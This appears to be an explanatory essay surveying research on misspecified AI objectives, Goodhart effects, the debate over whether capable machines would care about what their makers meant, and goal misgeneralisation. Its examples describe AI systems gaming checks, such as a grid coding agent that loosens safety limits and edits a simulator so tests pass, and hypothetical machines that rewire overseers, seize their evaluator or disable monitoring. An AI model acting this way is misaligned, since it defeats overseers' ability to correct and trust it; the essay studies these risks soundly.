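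Neth also considers the first condition too strict, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. We could map the sum of happiness and beauty onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which outcomes people prefer. The machine would make the same bad choice, but the theorem would no longer apply. Neth's own account starts from the simpler idea that a machine fully optimising the proxy can't reach the best feasible state if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum there. This is a much safer claim, but it shows only that people will miss the best outcome, not that they will get a terrible one.

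Leaving something out is only one way to get an objective wrong. A proxy might include everything people care about but give some of it the wrong weight, or it might measure something else that usually goes along with what they want.

### One wrong state out of four

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that are right almost everywhere. In its model, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of how close they are to human values, then let it optimise the world. The agent's values serve as a proxy for human values. A proxy is catastrophic if, as the agent's optimising power grows without limit, the average human value of the result always falls to that of the worst possible state.

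A simple example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The humans want both trains to go straight on. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| What happens | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

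The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four states. We can see what optimising power does by using one of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe. It starts with all four states equally likely, then makes each state's probability proportional to eᵏᵍ, where g is the agent's value for the state and k is the optimising power.

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
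|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

An error in the agent's objective hardly matters while the agent has too little power to affect much, but it comes to matter more than everything the agent got right as that power grows.

The general theorem covers any world with a finite number of states, N, that the humans don't value equally. If they consider none of the states perfect (a score of 1), a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever the test tolerates disagreement on even one state, or 1/N of the total. As in the railway example, the proof constructs this proxy by keeping the human value of every state except the worst, which gets a score of 1. A junction with 20 two-way switches has about a million settings, so the researchers would have to rule out disagreement on even one of them.

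The result is less severe if the humans think some states are perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to mark all of those states down as well, or some optimisers would choose one of them. If 100 states out of 1,000 are perfect, and the humans give at least three different scores overall, the proxy must be wrong about at least 101 states.

Cross and colleagues also consider worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of atoms in a box. They sample states at random and check that the agent's values are rarely far from the humans'. However strict they make the test, some catastrophic proxy will pass it. You can build one by adding a narrow spike to the human value function at the worst state. A random sample is less likely to hit a narrower spike, but a strong enough optimiser will still find its peak.

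A third result concerns an agent that values the right things but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose an agent that runs a restaurant cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but trades them off differently. It will still choose an efficient plan, meaning one where it couldn't improve either without making the other worse. But for any efficient plan, there is some such agent that would prefer it, and one of these plans serves as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. The potential harm from wrong weights therefore depends on how bad the worst efficient plan is for the owners.

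These theorems all show that a bad proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, with a strong test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with humanity. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function, and their model doesn't include those probabilities. Their definition of a catastrophe in the finite case is also relative. If the worst thing that could happen at the junction were a two-minute delay, a proxy that caused the delay would count as catastrophic.

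In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest comparing an agent's results with what would have happened without it, and with a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. They argue that the best possible outcome is a poor standard because an agent can fall short of it and still be useful. The worst possible outcome is also a poor standard because a malicious agent would aim for it, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that causes harm as a by-product. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than no robot, while a catastrophe undoes a large part of what people have built.

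### How much would people have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), attempts to show that a safe objective would need an impractical amount of information. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. It assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, and that the agent then learns how the world works and finds the plan with the highest expected score.

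One example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, and a serious blackout becomes much more likely. A less capable agent would be safer, since it probably couldn't write a change the company would accept. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but there may be far too many others to list.

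The theorem uses four quantities:

- The safety threshold, t, is the average value to people below which the agent's performance counts as catastrophic. Outcomes have values between −1 and 1.
- The uninformed baseline, q, describes a powerful agent whose objective carries no information about what people want. It is the average value of what such an agent achieves, plus half the standard deviation.
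- The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the different ways the world might turn out to be. The theorem uses the figure for the most attainable outcome.
- The information is the number of bits that the objective carries about people's true preferences. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

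If the agent's average performance is at least t, then

bits ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

Suppose t is 0.5 and q is 0.01. The first term in the square brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50, or 2.82. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or −0.49. They add up to 2.33 bits. If p is 0.001, the objective needs at least 2.33/0.001, or about 2,300 bits. If p is one in a billion, it needs about 2.3 billion.

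A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and we divide all the outcomes at random into 1,000 piles. Only the outcomes in one pile will turn out to be possible, and the designer doesn't know which pile. The agent finds out, and picks the outcome in that pile that its objective ranks highest. For the agent to have a 50% chance of being safe, the top-ranked outcomes of about half the piles must be safe. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per pile, or at least 2,330 bits for all 1,000 piles.

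Suppose people supply this information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, as they do for a reward model. Each choice carries at most one bit. At one choice a minute, one person would need about five eight-hour days to supply 2,300 bits and roughly 19,000 years of full-time work to supply 2.3 billion. But 2.3 billion bits is less than 300 megabytes. Developers train language models on far more text than that, and a lot of it contains some information about what people want, so even the larger figure isn't obviously out of reach.

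Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of back-up outcomes in case the preferred ones were impossible. But the formula gives terabytes per outcome only if q is far smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At that value, the expression in square brackets comes to only about 165 bits.

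The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If the agent learned that people hated one blackout, it would learn nothing about whether they hated any other, even one that started a second later. This assumption is unrealistic, and it accounts for much of the difficulty. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of outcomes that people value equally, with independence only between groups. The result then depends on the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a group.

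Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is reasonable for groups of near-identical outcomes, but "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" covers many different outcomes, and at least one of them is nearly always possible. If a group had an attainability of 0.9, the bound would fall from billions of bits to 2.6. The difficulty is defining a group that broad without including anything terrible, and the theorem doesn't measure that difficulty.

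It also assumes that the range of possible outcomes carries no information about what people want. The later paper gives a reason to doubt this: people evolved to suit the world and have long been changing it to suit themselves.

### How much can a small error cost?

There is also a simple result that points the other way. Let u(x) be the true value of a plan x and s(x) be the machine's score for it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e for any plan the machine could choose. Call the truly best plan B and the machine's choice M. Then

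u(M) ≥ s(M) − e ≥ s(B) − e ≥ u(B) − 2e

The first step holds because the machine overrates M, the plan it chose, by at most e. The second holds because the machine chose M, so M scores at least as high on its objective as B, the best plan. The third holds because the machine underrates B by at most e. M is therefore worse than B by at most 2e. If values run from 0 to 1 and the error is never more than 0.05, people lose at most 0.1, however powerful the optimiser is.

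This bound doesn't help with any of the earlier examples, because each has a large error somewhere. When the machine ignores ln b, its error grows without limit as b approaches zero. The railway agent is wrong about only one state, but its error there is the full width of the scale. Cross and colleagues' test limits how often the agent's error exceeds a small amount, while the 2e bound requires a limit on the largest possible error.

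Reward errors that are small at each step can also add up to a large error over a whole plan. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through a useful intermediate state on its way to a valuable goal. After reaching the goal, it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent can reach it once every 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the agent can earn 5 per step by staying there forever. That is 50 times its average from pursuing the goal, even though the error is only a twentieth of the goal's reward.

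Developers can measure errors only on the cases they test. Suppose that one plan in a million is a disaster that the objective scores above every good plan. Testers who try 10,000 plans at random have a 99% chance of missing all the disasters. An optimiser that compares 10 random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a disaster, so it will seem safe. One that compares 10 million plans is almost certain to choose one. The errors are equally common in both cases, but the stronger optimiser compares many more plans, so it is more likely to come across a disaster and choose it for its high score.

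Testers can do better by searching for overrated plans themselves, but they can only check the plans their search finds, and a more capable optimiser may search further.

### Heavy tails and light tails

Stronger optimisation doesn't always make an error more harmful, even when the error has no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the machine's score as the true value plus an error:

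score = V + X

Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of its true value V and an error X, and that V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. If you pick an answer with a score of 10, you should expect a true value of 5 and an error of 5. If you pick one with a score of 20, you should expect a true value of 10 and an error of 10. The error grows, but so does the true value, so you would still want the higher score.

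The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. An extremely high score is then almost certainly the result of an extreme error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the true value V and the error X are independent and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of an answer falls back towards the average for all answers as its score becomes very high, and choosing an answer at random would give that same average.

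Developers use a penalty to keep a language model close to its starting point, but this may not prevent trouble, because a model that has barely changed can still raise its average score through rare, very large errors. Suppose that in the starting model the chance of an error above any level z is 1/z², so an error above 1,000 has a chance of one in a million. If training raises that chance to 1 in 100, the average score rises by at least about 10, and the model's distance from its starting point is 0.08. If training instead raises the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to 1 in 100,000, the average score still rises by at least about 10, but the distance is only 0.00015.

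By moving further into the tail, the model can get an arbitrarily high average score for an arbitrarily small penalty. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so people gain almost nothing. This doesn't work if the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is also light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error, gradually relaxing the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit.

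They then looked at real reward models to see which case applied. They used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 pieces of text written by a language model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best examples were so improbable that a model would have to move 13 units from its starting point to produce one in 1% of its outputs, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against heavy tails in that reward model.

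The light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues found are limited evidence that stronger optimisation is safe. The theorem for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which they think is probably false in practice. If making an answer look better also makes it less accurate, a higher score can mean a worse answer even without extreme errors. They tested only two reward models, neither large by current standards, and later models may have different errors. A light-tailed score also suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. Reward hacking is possible whatever the shape of the tail.

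### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky has argued more broadly that human value is fragile. He gives examples of futures that get nearly everything right but leave out one thing. People with no sense of boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever, and people with no concern for reality might spend their lives in simulations. Without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy any of it. He also suggests that if you had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began changing it at random, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

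Carlsmith sets out what seems to be the underlying argument. Two sets of values may agree about the limited range of situations people normally meet, but their agreement may break down in the far larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. If it breaks down completely, the outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong values is no better for us than one chosen at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

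This story is plausible, but as Carlsmith points out, it isn't a proof. Someone still has to explain when and why the agreement would break down. Yudkowsky's examples are also very specific. Removing consciousness from the future is a small change to a written definition but an enormous change to what people care about, so we can't infer from these cases what a typical small error would do.

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument proves too much, because human values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of repeated bliss or happy lives in simulations, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost nearly all its value. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure would each want to fill the universe with something the other considers slightly wrong. If every small difference is fatal under extreme optimisation, then nearly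 everyone is a paperclip maximiser from everyone else's point of view.

One reply is that people would agree if they thought about their values for long enough. That might be true, but Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has defended. He expects that a great many people, given that much power, would produce a future far better than paperclips. If so, some differences in values are survivable, and anyone arguing for fragility has to explain why an AI's differences would be worse. An AI's values might be much further from ours than any human's are. Or the reason might be that many human desires level off once people have enough, in which case designers could try to build AI systems whose values level off too.

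## Would a very capable machine not understand what its makers meant?

Nobody who asks for as many paperclips as possible wants the Earth converted into them. A machine clever enough to outwit every government would presumably know this, and it could probably list every other difference between its objective and what people value. One objection to the paperclip story is therefore that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would not misunderstand such a simple request.

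### Dopamine, smiley faces and factory managers

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks a popular thought experiment similar to the paperclip maximiser, in which programmers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore argues that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed rewiring our brains so that we were happiest sitting in bottles. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing.

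Hibbard had made a similar point about Yudkowsky's galaxy of molecular smiley faces. The story requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard developed the point in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time. He argued that human values are part of the world, so a machine with an accurate model of the world will also have a model of human values. People learn what their friends and families value by spending time with them, and he thought a much more intelligent machine should be able to do the same.

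Hibbard was more worried about a machine that understands its owners perfectly, because it might dominate everyone else on behalf of a few rich and powerful people.

The blogger Alexander Kruel argued that practical goals carry implicit constraints. A factory manager who asks for more paperclips wants them this year, within budget and without breaking the law. These constraints are part of the request, even though the manager would never think to mention them. A machine that ignored them would be bad at its job, just like one that made the paperclips from an unsuitable material.

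These are good arguments that a very capable machine would know what its makers meant. Showing that it would be safe also requires showing that it would act on that knowledge.

### Knowing and caring

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with Yudkowsky's institute, replied to Loosemore's earlier statements of the objection. Bensinger imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and getting a heap of ashes. In his example, the machine understands what he meant and isn't stupid, weak or malicious, but it has a different goal.

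Muehlhauser had made the same reply to Hibbard the year before, writing that "capability does not imply motivation". We understand, for example, that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, but we use contraceptives anyway.

We can test the reply by asking which part of a machine's design turns its understanding into action. Suppose a machine is considering three plans and can predict their results perfectly. It scores them in three ways, each out of 100:

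| Plan | Pleasure produced | Programmers' approval afterwards | Programmers' approval if asked now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure diseases and reduce poverty | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Put the public on a dopamine drip | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewire the programmers to approve, then put the public on the drip | 99 | 100 | 0 |

If the programmers' code maximises pleasure, the machine chooses the drip. If the code maximises their later approval, the machine rewires them first. If it maximises the approval they would give now, the machine cures diseases. The machine understands the programmers equally well in all three cases, because it knows all nine numbers, but its code uses a different column to choose in each case.

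A machine with a hand-coded goal uses its understanding of its makers like any other knowledge about the world, to pursue that goal. This understanding helps the machine predict that its makers will object, and perhaps stop them from interfering.

A machine that acts by interpreting instructions is different, because its understanding of the request determines what it tries to do. If it becomes better at working out what people mean, it also becomes better at doing what they want, and Kruel's implicit constraints would apply automatically. The objection is therefore much stronger for this kind of machine, as long as its interpretation controls its behaviour.

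Even the third column leaves problems unsolved, because the programmers' answer may depend on how somebody describes the plan to them, and they may approve of something they would regret.

### Would it doubt itself?

Loosemore anticipated the reply about motivation and thought it contained a contradiction. A programmer could add what he calls checking code, which compares the machine's plans with what its makers said they intended. In 2011 Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first.

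The two men have different programs in mind. One follows a rule, "Do nothing until the programmers say yes", and would break it by rewiring the programmers first. The other maximises a score, the programmers' satisfaction, which rewiring them would raise. Loosemore is right that the first program need not behave like the second. But somebody still has to make the rule precise, because taken literally it would prevent the machine from asking for permission.

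Loosemore's deeper argument is that the frightening stories assume a machine that can never question its own conclusions, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. If its engineers told it that the drip was a terrible mistake, it would have excellent reasons to suspect a fault in its reasoning.

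It is sensible to demand that a machine doubt itself, but the effect of that doubt depends on what the machine is unsure about. Suppose it can either improve people's lives for a guaranteed score of 60 or use the drip, which scores 100 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

- **A machine that is unsure of the facts.** It is 90% confident that the drip will produce pleasure, so it expects a score of 90. The engineers remind it that it makes mistakes, and its confidence falls to 70%. It still expects 70 from the drip, which is more than 60.
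- **A machine that is unsure of its goal.** It has to find out what people mean by happiness, and is 90% confident that drugged pleasure counts. The engineers protest, and its confidence falls to 1%. It now expects a score of 1 from the drip and chooses to improve people's lives.

A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of Loosemore's argument, points out that the protest "That isn't what we meant" is strong evidence about what the engineers meant but almost no evidence about what dopamine does. On Yudkowsky's view, the machine would understand from the protests that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

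Loosemore also predicts that a machine with a rigid, logical design would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as something safer, which he calls a swarm relaxation system. In such a system, a great many weak influences jointly determine each decision, and no single goal statement controls the result. He says that about seven billion people already work this way, and that no system of the rigid kind exists at a human level.

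The original paper says such a machine would modify itself "to make itself safe". A later version, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that it would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer". The weaker claim is easier to believe. A machine might well improve its reasoning by taking more context into account, but a pleasure maximiser would do so to produce more pleasure. The seven billion examples also include everyone who has ever used a contraceptive to have sex without the reproduction it evolved for.

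His doubts about the design itself have proved more accurate. He expected capable machines not to be built around an explicit utility function, and today's language models don't use one when they answer a request.

### Which comes first?

If understanding is not enough, the obvious remedy is to make the machine care about what its makers meant. Its makers could program it to make paperclips as they intended, or to adopt better values once it could understand them.

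Bensinger argued that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, but only after they had written its goal. He assumed that programmers would start with a "seed", a fairly simple AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. They have to write the seed's goal at the beginning, when neither they nor the seed can say exactly what human values are. They would also have to write an instruction to "become friendly when you understand friendliness" at that point. The finished superintelligence would know what they had meant by it, but it would follow whatever they had actually coded the seed to look for.

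He also doubted that programmers could solve the problem of meaning first. Building a machine that understood "be friendly" might be at least as hard as building a friendly machine, and its makers would still have to make it act on that understanding.

Muehlhauser compared the task to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He asked Hibbard how anyone would write "learn human values and maximise that" as a utility function, and added that most of the difficulty was in building an AI that could be given such a goal at all.

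Hibbard replied that machines should learn values from examples, as they had learned language. Programs that learned from large amounts of real speech and writing had done better than programs built on linguists' rules, and he expected the same for values. Every reasonable person regards human extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so an accurate model of human values would rank it that low too, and a machine that maximised those values would not kill people for their atoms.

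Hibbard proposed that designers use the learned model of human values as the machine's utility function. He was not relying on the machine to become benevolent by itself, so he and Muehlhauser agreed about much of the logic but disagreed about how hard the engineering would be. Hibbard also admitted that the model might need what he called "semantic surgery", because some groups of people want to subjugate or exterminate others.

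### Could it think better of its goal?

Some philosophers think the distinction between knowing and caring is too sharp. People sometimes conclude that their goals are foolish and choose new ones. These philosophers argue that if a machine can think about everything else, it should be able to think about whether paperclips are worth making.

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept the first premise only for general intelligence, like ours but greater, because a machine would need that to escape human control. They accept the second only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to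 find good ways of reaching a goal that somebody has given the machine.

A chess program has a great deal of instrumental intelligence, but it never considers anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that electricity, money and human opponents also affect its chances of winning. An adult playing chess with a child can look beyond the board too, and may decide that it would be kinder to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine should be able to work out what else affects its chances of winning, but not consider whether it should win.

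They illustrate this with an imaginary superhuman Go player. In the usual story, it can think, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and can plan to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but it apparently never thinks, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find the distinction between these thoughts arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the usual argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that the machine can think about ethics. It can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means winning fewer games of Go, the machine will conclude that the killing isn't bad. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine may agree that the killing is very bad and do it anyway, because its goal is to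 win at Go.

The machine can also consider whether it ought to have a different goal. Häggström relies on Bostrom's point that the machine would judge any new goal by its current one, so it would usually keep making paperclips.

Häggström offers an exception in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the machine will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser calculates that there will be more paperclips if it stops valuing them, so it adopts the new goal.

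This is a good answer to the charge that the argument is inconsistent. A machine can be extremely capable, think about ethics and still make paperclips. But Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumes that the machine has a stable final goal by which it judges its other goals. People may have no such goal, as he acknowledges, and this could be why they are so easily talked into new ones. A machine built more like a person might also be persuadable, which could be good or bad.

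His reply would also fail if three controversial claims in philosophy were all true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that discovers them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. Even if it held, we might not like the result. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which nearly all the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure and humanity would keep the Milky Way.

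### Learning what a paperclip is for

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, looks for ethics in how the machine would work out what counts as a paperclip. Nobody could settle every borderline case in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

But learning requires a standard of success. If the machine has a standard for judging its final goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if it has none, any change to the goal is arbitrary. Petersen tries to resolve this dilemma by using coherence as the standard. The machine would adjust its beliefs and its interpretations of the goal, all of them open to revision, until they fitted together as well as possible.

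He then argues that coherence would lead the machine towards other people's goals:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. Somebody who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays will book painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, then cancel in horror when the day arrives.
2. Software can copy, divide and rewrite itself, so the machine will see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that continues its project.
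3. The same connection runs backwards, to the designers who gave the machine its project. They wanted paperclips for holding paper, so the machine will want useful ones.
4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's goals, so the machine ends up trying to reconcile everyone's. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is the weakest. A machine has a reason to care whether its successors share its goals, because they will carry out its plans, but it has no similar reason to adopt the goals of its predecessors. Evolution shaped our ancestors to spread their genes, yet few of us feel that coherence obliges us to have as many children as possible.

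A machine could also fill in the details of its goal without any such reasoning, for example by using the output of an image classifier. Petersen accepts that the argument may not apply to a simple goal that somebody could specify exactly, such as a clip of a certain alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, which is not very reassuring if the alternative is extinction.

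### What language models changed

Bensinger expected programmers to write a machine's goal before the machine could understand it. Developers of language models instead train a model to follow instructions after it has learned from human writing, when it already has some grasp of what words like "helpful" and "harmful" mean.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4's behaviour should have made Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, more optimistic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

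The claim was about a problem in between, which MIRI's writers called value identification, the problem of producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 would state which outcomes were good, with an accuracy that Barnett thought was approaching an average person's. Developers could soon ask such a model to judge any outcome and use its answers as the function h that nobody had known how to write.

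Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything in particular into its preferences. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if you could build the machine but shouldn't make you much more hopeful that you can.

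He said he had stressed the complexity of human values because a complicated goal is a smaller target, which makes this hard task harder. But if developers had no control over a machine's goal, even a simple one would be hard to hit, since a goal that takes only 20 bits to specify is one of about a million possibilities. Complexity matters most if developers have some control but not enough. Barnett's proposal would help in that case, because "do whatever this function scores highly" is much shorter than a full description of human values.

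Another reply was that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, because a stranger would know almost nothing about the decision and take several minutes to answer, while a model could read all the details and evaluate thousands of plans an hour. The model might also be part of the system that makes the plans.

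A more serious difficulty is how good the function has to be. Barnett thought human-level judgement was enough, because Yudkowsky's own examples required no more. In one of them, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a wish-granting device could satisfy this by throwing her out of the building. Any adult could have identified this as a bad way to grant the wish, and so could GPT-4.

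But a strong optimiser may still pick the rare plan that such a function badly misjudges. For this reason, Nate Soares of MIRI denied that GPT-4's moral knowledge was in the right form to connect to a superintelligent optimiser. Yudkowsky added that any such function has to exist physically, as a person with a button or a program on a computer, so a powerful machine might seize control of it. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, partly because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it.

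### What the older texts say

Much of this argument was about who had said what, and the older texts support part of each side's account.

At MIRI, Muehlhauser in 2012 and Bensinger in 2013 distinguished understanding what people mean from caring about it, long before language models. A technical agenda from 2017, which Barnett quotes, says that building systems that can "figure out the intended goals" isn't enough, because somebody must also build them to pursue those goals. The contraceptive example comes from the same passage.

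They also said that specifying the goal would be hard. The agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares warned that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But the paper's abstract also says that a machine that understood its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. In 2017, Soares explained why Mickey Mouse's broom floods the room, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about.

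An article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, describes an ideal function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. It says that having this function "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett reads this as evidence that MIRI considered value identification central. That seems right, but the function has to do far more than a chatbot does, because it must evaluate any arrangement of matter, including ones that no human has ever described.

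The biggest surprise was how early machines became good at language. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, machines that understood English would have arrived almost too late to help anyone design a safe machine. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language ability as good as GPT-3's or GPT-4's so soon.

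Barnett's narrow claim therefore holds up well. People can now get usable, roughly human judgements of outcomes from a machine that hasn't taken over the world, and MIRI's older writings made this sound much harder than it turned out to be. But those writings treated motivation as a separate problem, and a model's good answers to moral questions don't solve it.

A year later, Barnett thought he had phrased the argument carelessly and restated it more simply: around 2015, many people who worried about AI imagined a machine that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This behaviour is some evidence about the models' motivation as well as their understanding. It is weaker evidence about a far more powerful future machine, since a model may behave well because it cares about the user's intentions or because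 behaving well earned high scores in training.

### How much does it have to care?

Yudkowsky and Soares have more recently argued that current methods will produce AIs with a messy mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that alien motivations would be a serious problem in a machine that optimised the whole future according to its own values, and that even human-like motivations with small flaws might be. But it argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that this goal has much more "error tolerance".

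Such a system need not share all our values. The most important motivations are those that make it reject "options for rogue behavior", such as disabling its own monitoring. A paperclip machine with these motivations would still stop when its owner told it to, even if it had no views about human flourishing.

This widens the range of acceptable goals, but developers still have to give the machine one of them. The contraceptive example suggests that they could easily fail, since natural selection produced creatures that don't share its "goal" even when they understand it. However, our ancestors had no concept of spreading their genes, so evolution could not have made them want to do that as such. A language model already has a concept of what its users want when developers begin to train its behaviour, so training can build on that concept.

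## Does a trained system pursue the objective it was trained on?

Developers train a language model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They can't write the goal "do what the user wants" directly into the model, even if it understands the phrase. A model pursuing a different goal may earn the same scores, so a model's goal need not match the objective it was trained on. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two match.

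### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2021 and was published at a conference in 2022, trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran straight past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles.

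The reward function was exact, and it correctly rewarded the coin. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, and compare a program that looks for coins with one that always runs right:

| | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks for the coin** | 10 | 10 |
| **Runs right** | 10 | 0 |

If a fraction q of the training levels have the coin somewhere else, the program that looks for coins earns an average of 10q more points per level. Even a q of 1% would give it an advantage of 0.1 points per level. When q is 0, the two programs earn the same number of points, so the reward does not favor either one during training.

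Training may favour running right because it is probably easier to learn than looking for a coin. Running right works the same way on every level and doesn't require recognising a coin on the screen. Maier and colleagues note that neural networks, the webs of adjustable numbers inside most modern AI, tend to learn simple shortcuts like this. In one of their examples, a program trained to recognise insects in photographs fails when the background is unusual because it has learned to associate leaves with insects.

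### Red things, crosses or red crosses?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more systematically which goals agents learn. They trained agents to find an object in a small maze. Reaching the object earned the agent 1 point, and every other move lost it 0.1 points. An agent that has only earned points from red crosses might be looking for red things, for crosses or only for red crosses, and it would get the maximum score in training with any of these goals.

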